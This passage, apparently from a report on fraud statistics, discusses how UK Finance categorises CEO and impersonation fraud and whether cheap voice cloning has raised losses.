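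If the company's bank did report the theft, it also had to choose a category. A fraud that begins with a false chief executive and ends with a false lawyer looks like CEO fraud, but a bank that heard only about the lawyer might have recorded it as another kind of impersonation. Some companies don't tell anyone they were defrauded, and a business that sells financial technology has more reason than most to keep quiet about it. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) describes fraud as underreported.

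UK Finance categorizes cases by the story the criminal used, the type of payment and the channel. It doesn't separate cases that involved AI, so it counts impersonation with a cloned voice the same way as impersonation by a skilled mimic.

The British trend nevertheless offers some evidence about the effect of voice cloning on fraud. Payment Expert (2026) reported that CEO, invoice and impersonation fraud fell to multi-year lows in 2025 and together made up less than a quarter of authorised fraud losses, compared with more than half in 2020. Voice cloning became cheap during those years, so if it had made fake executives much more convincing, losses should have risen, unless better checks by banks and companies offset the effect. But CEO fraud is such a small category that recording one £9 million theft in a different year or category could reverse the trend.
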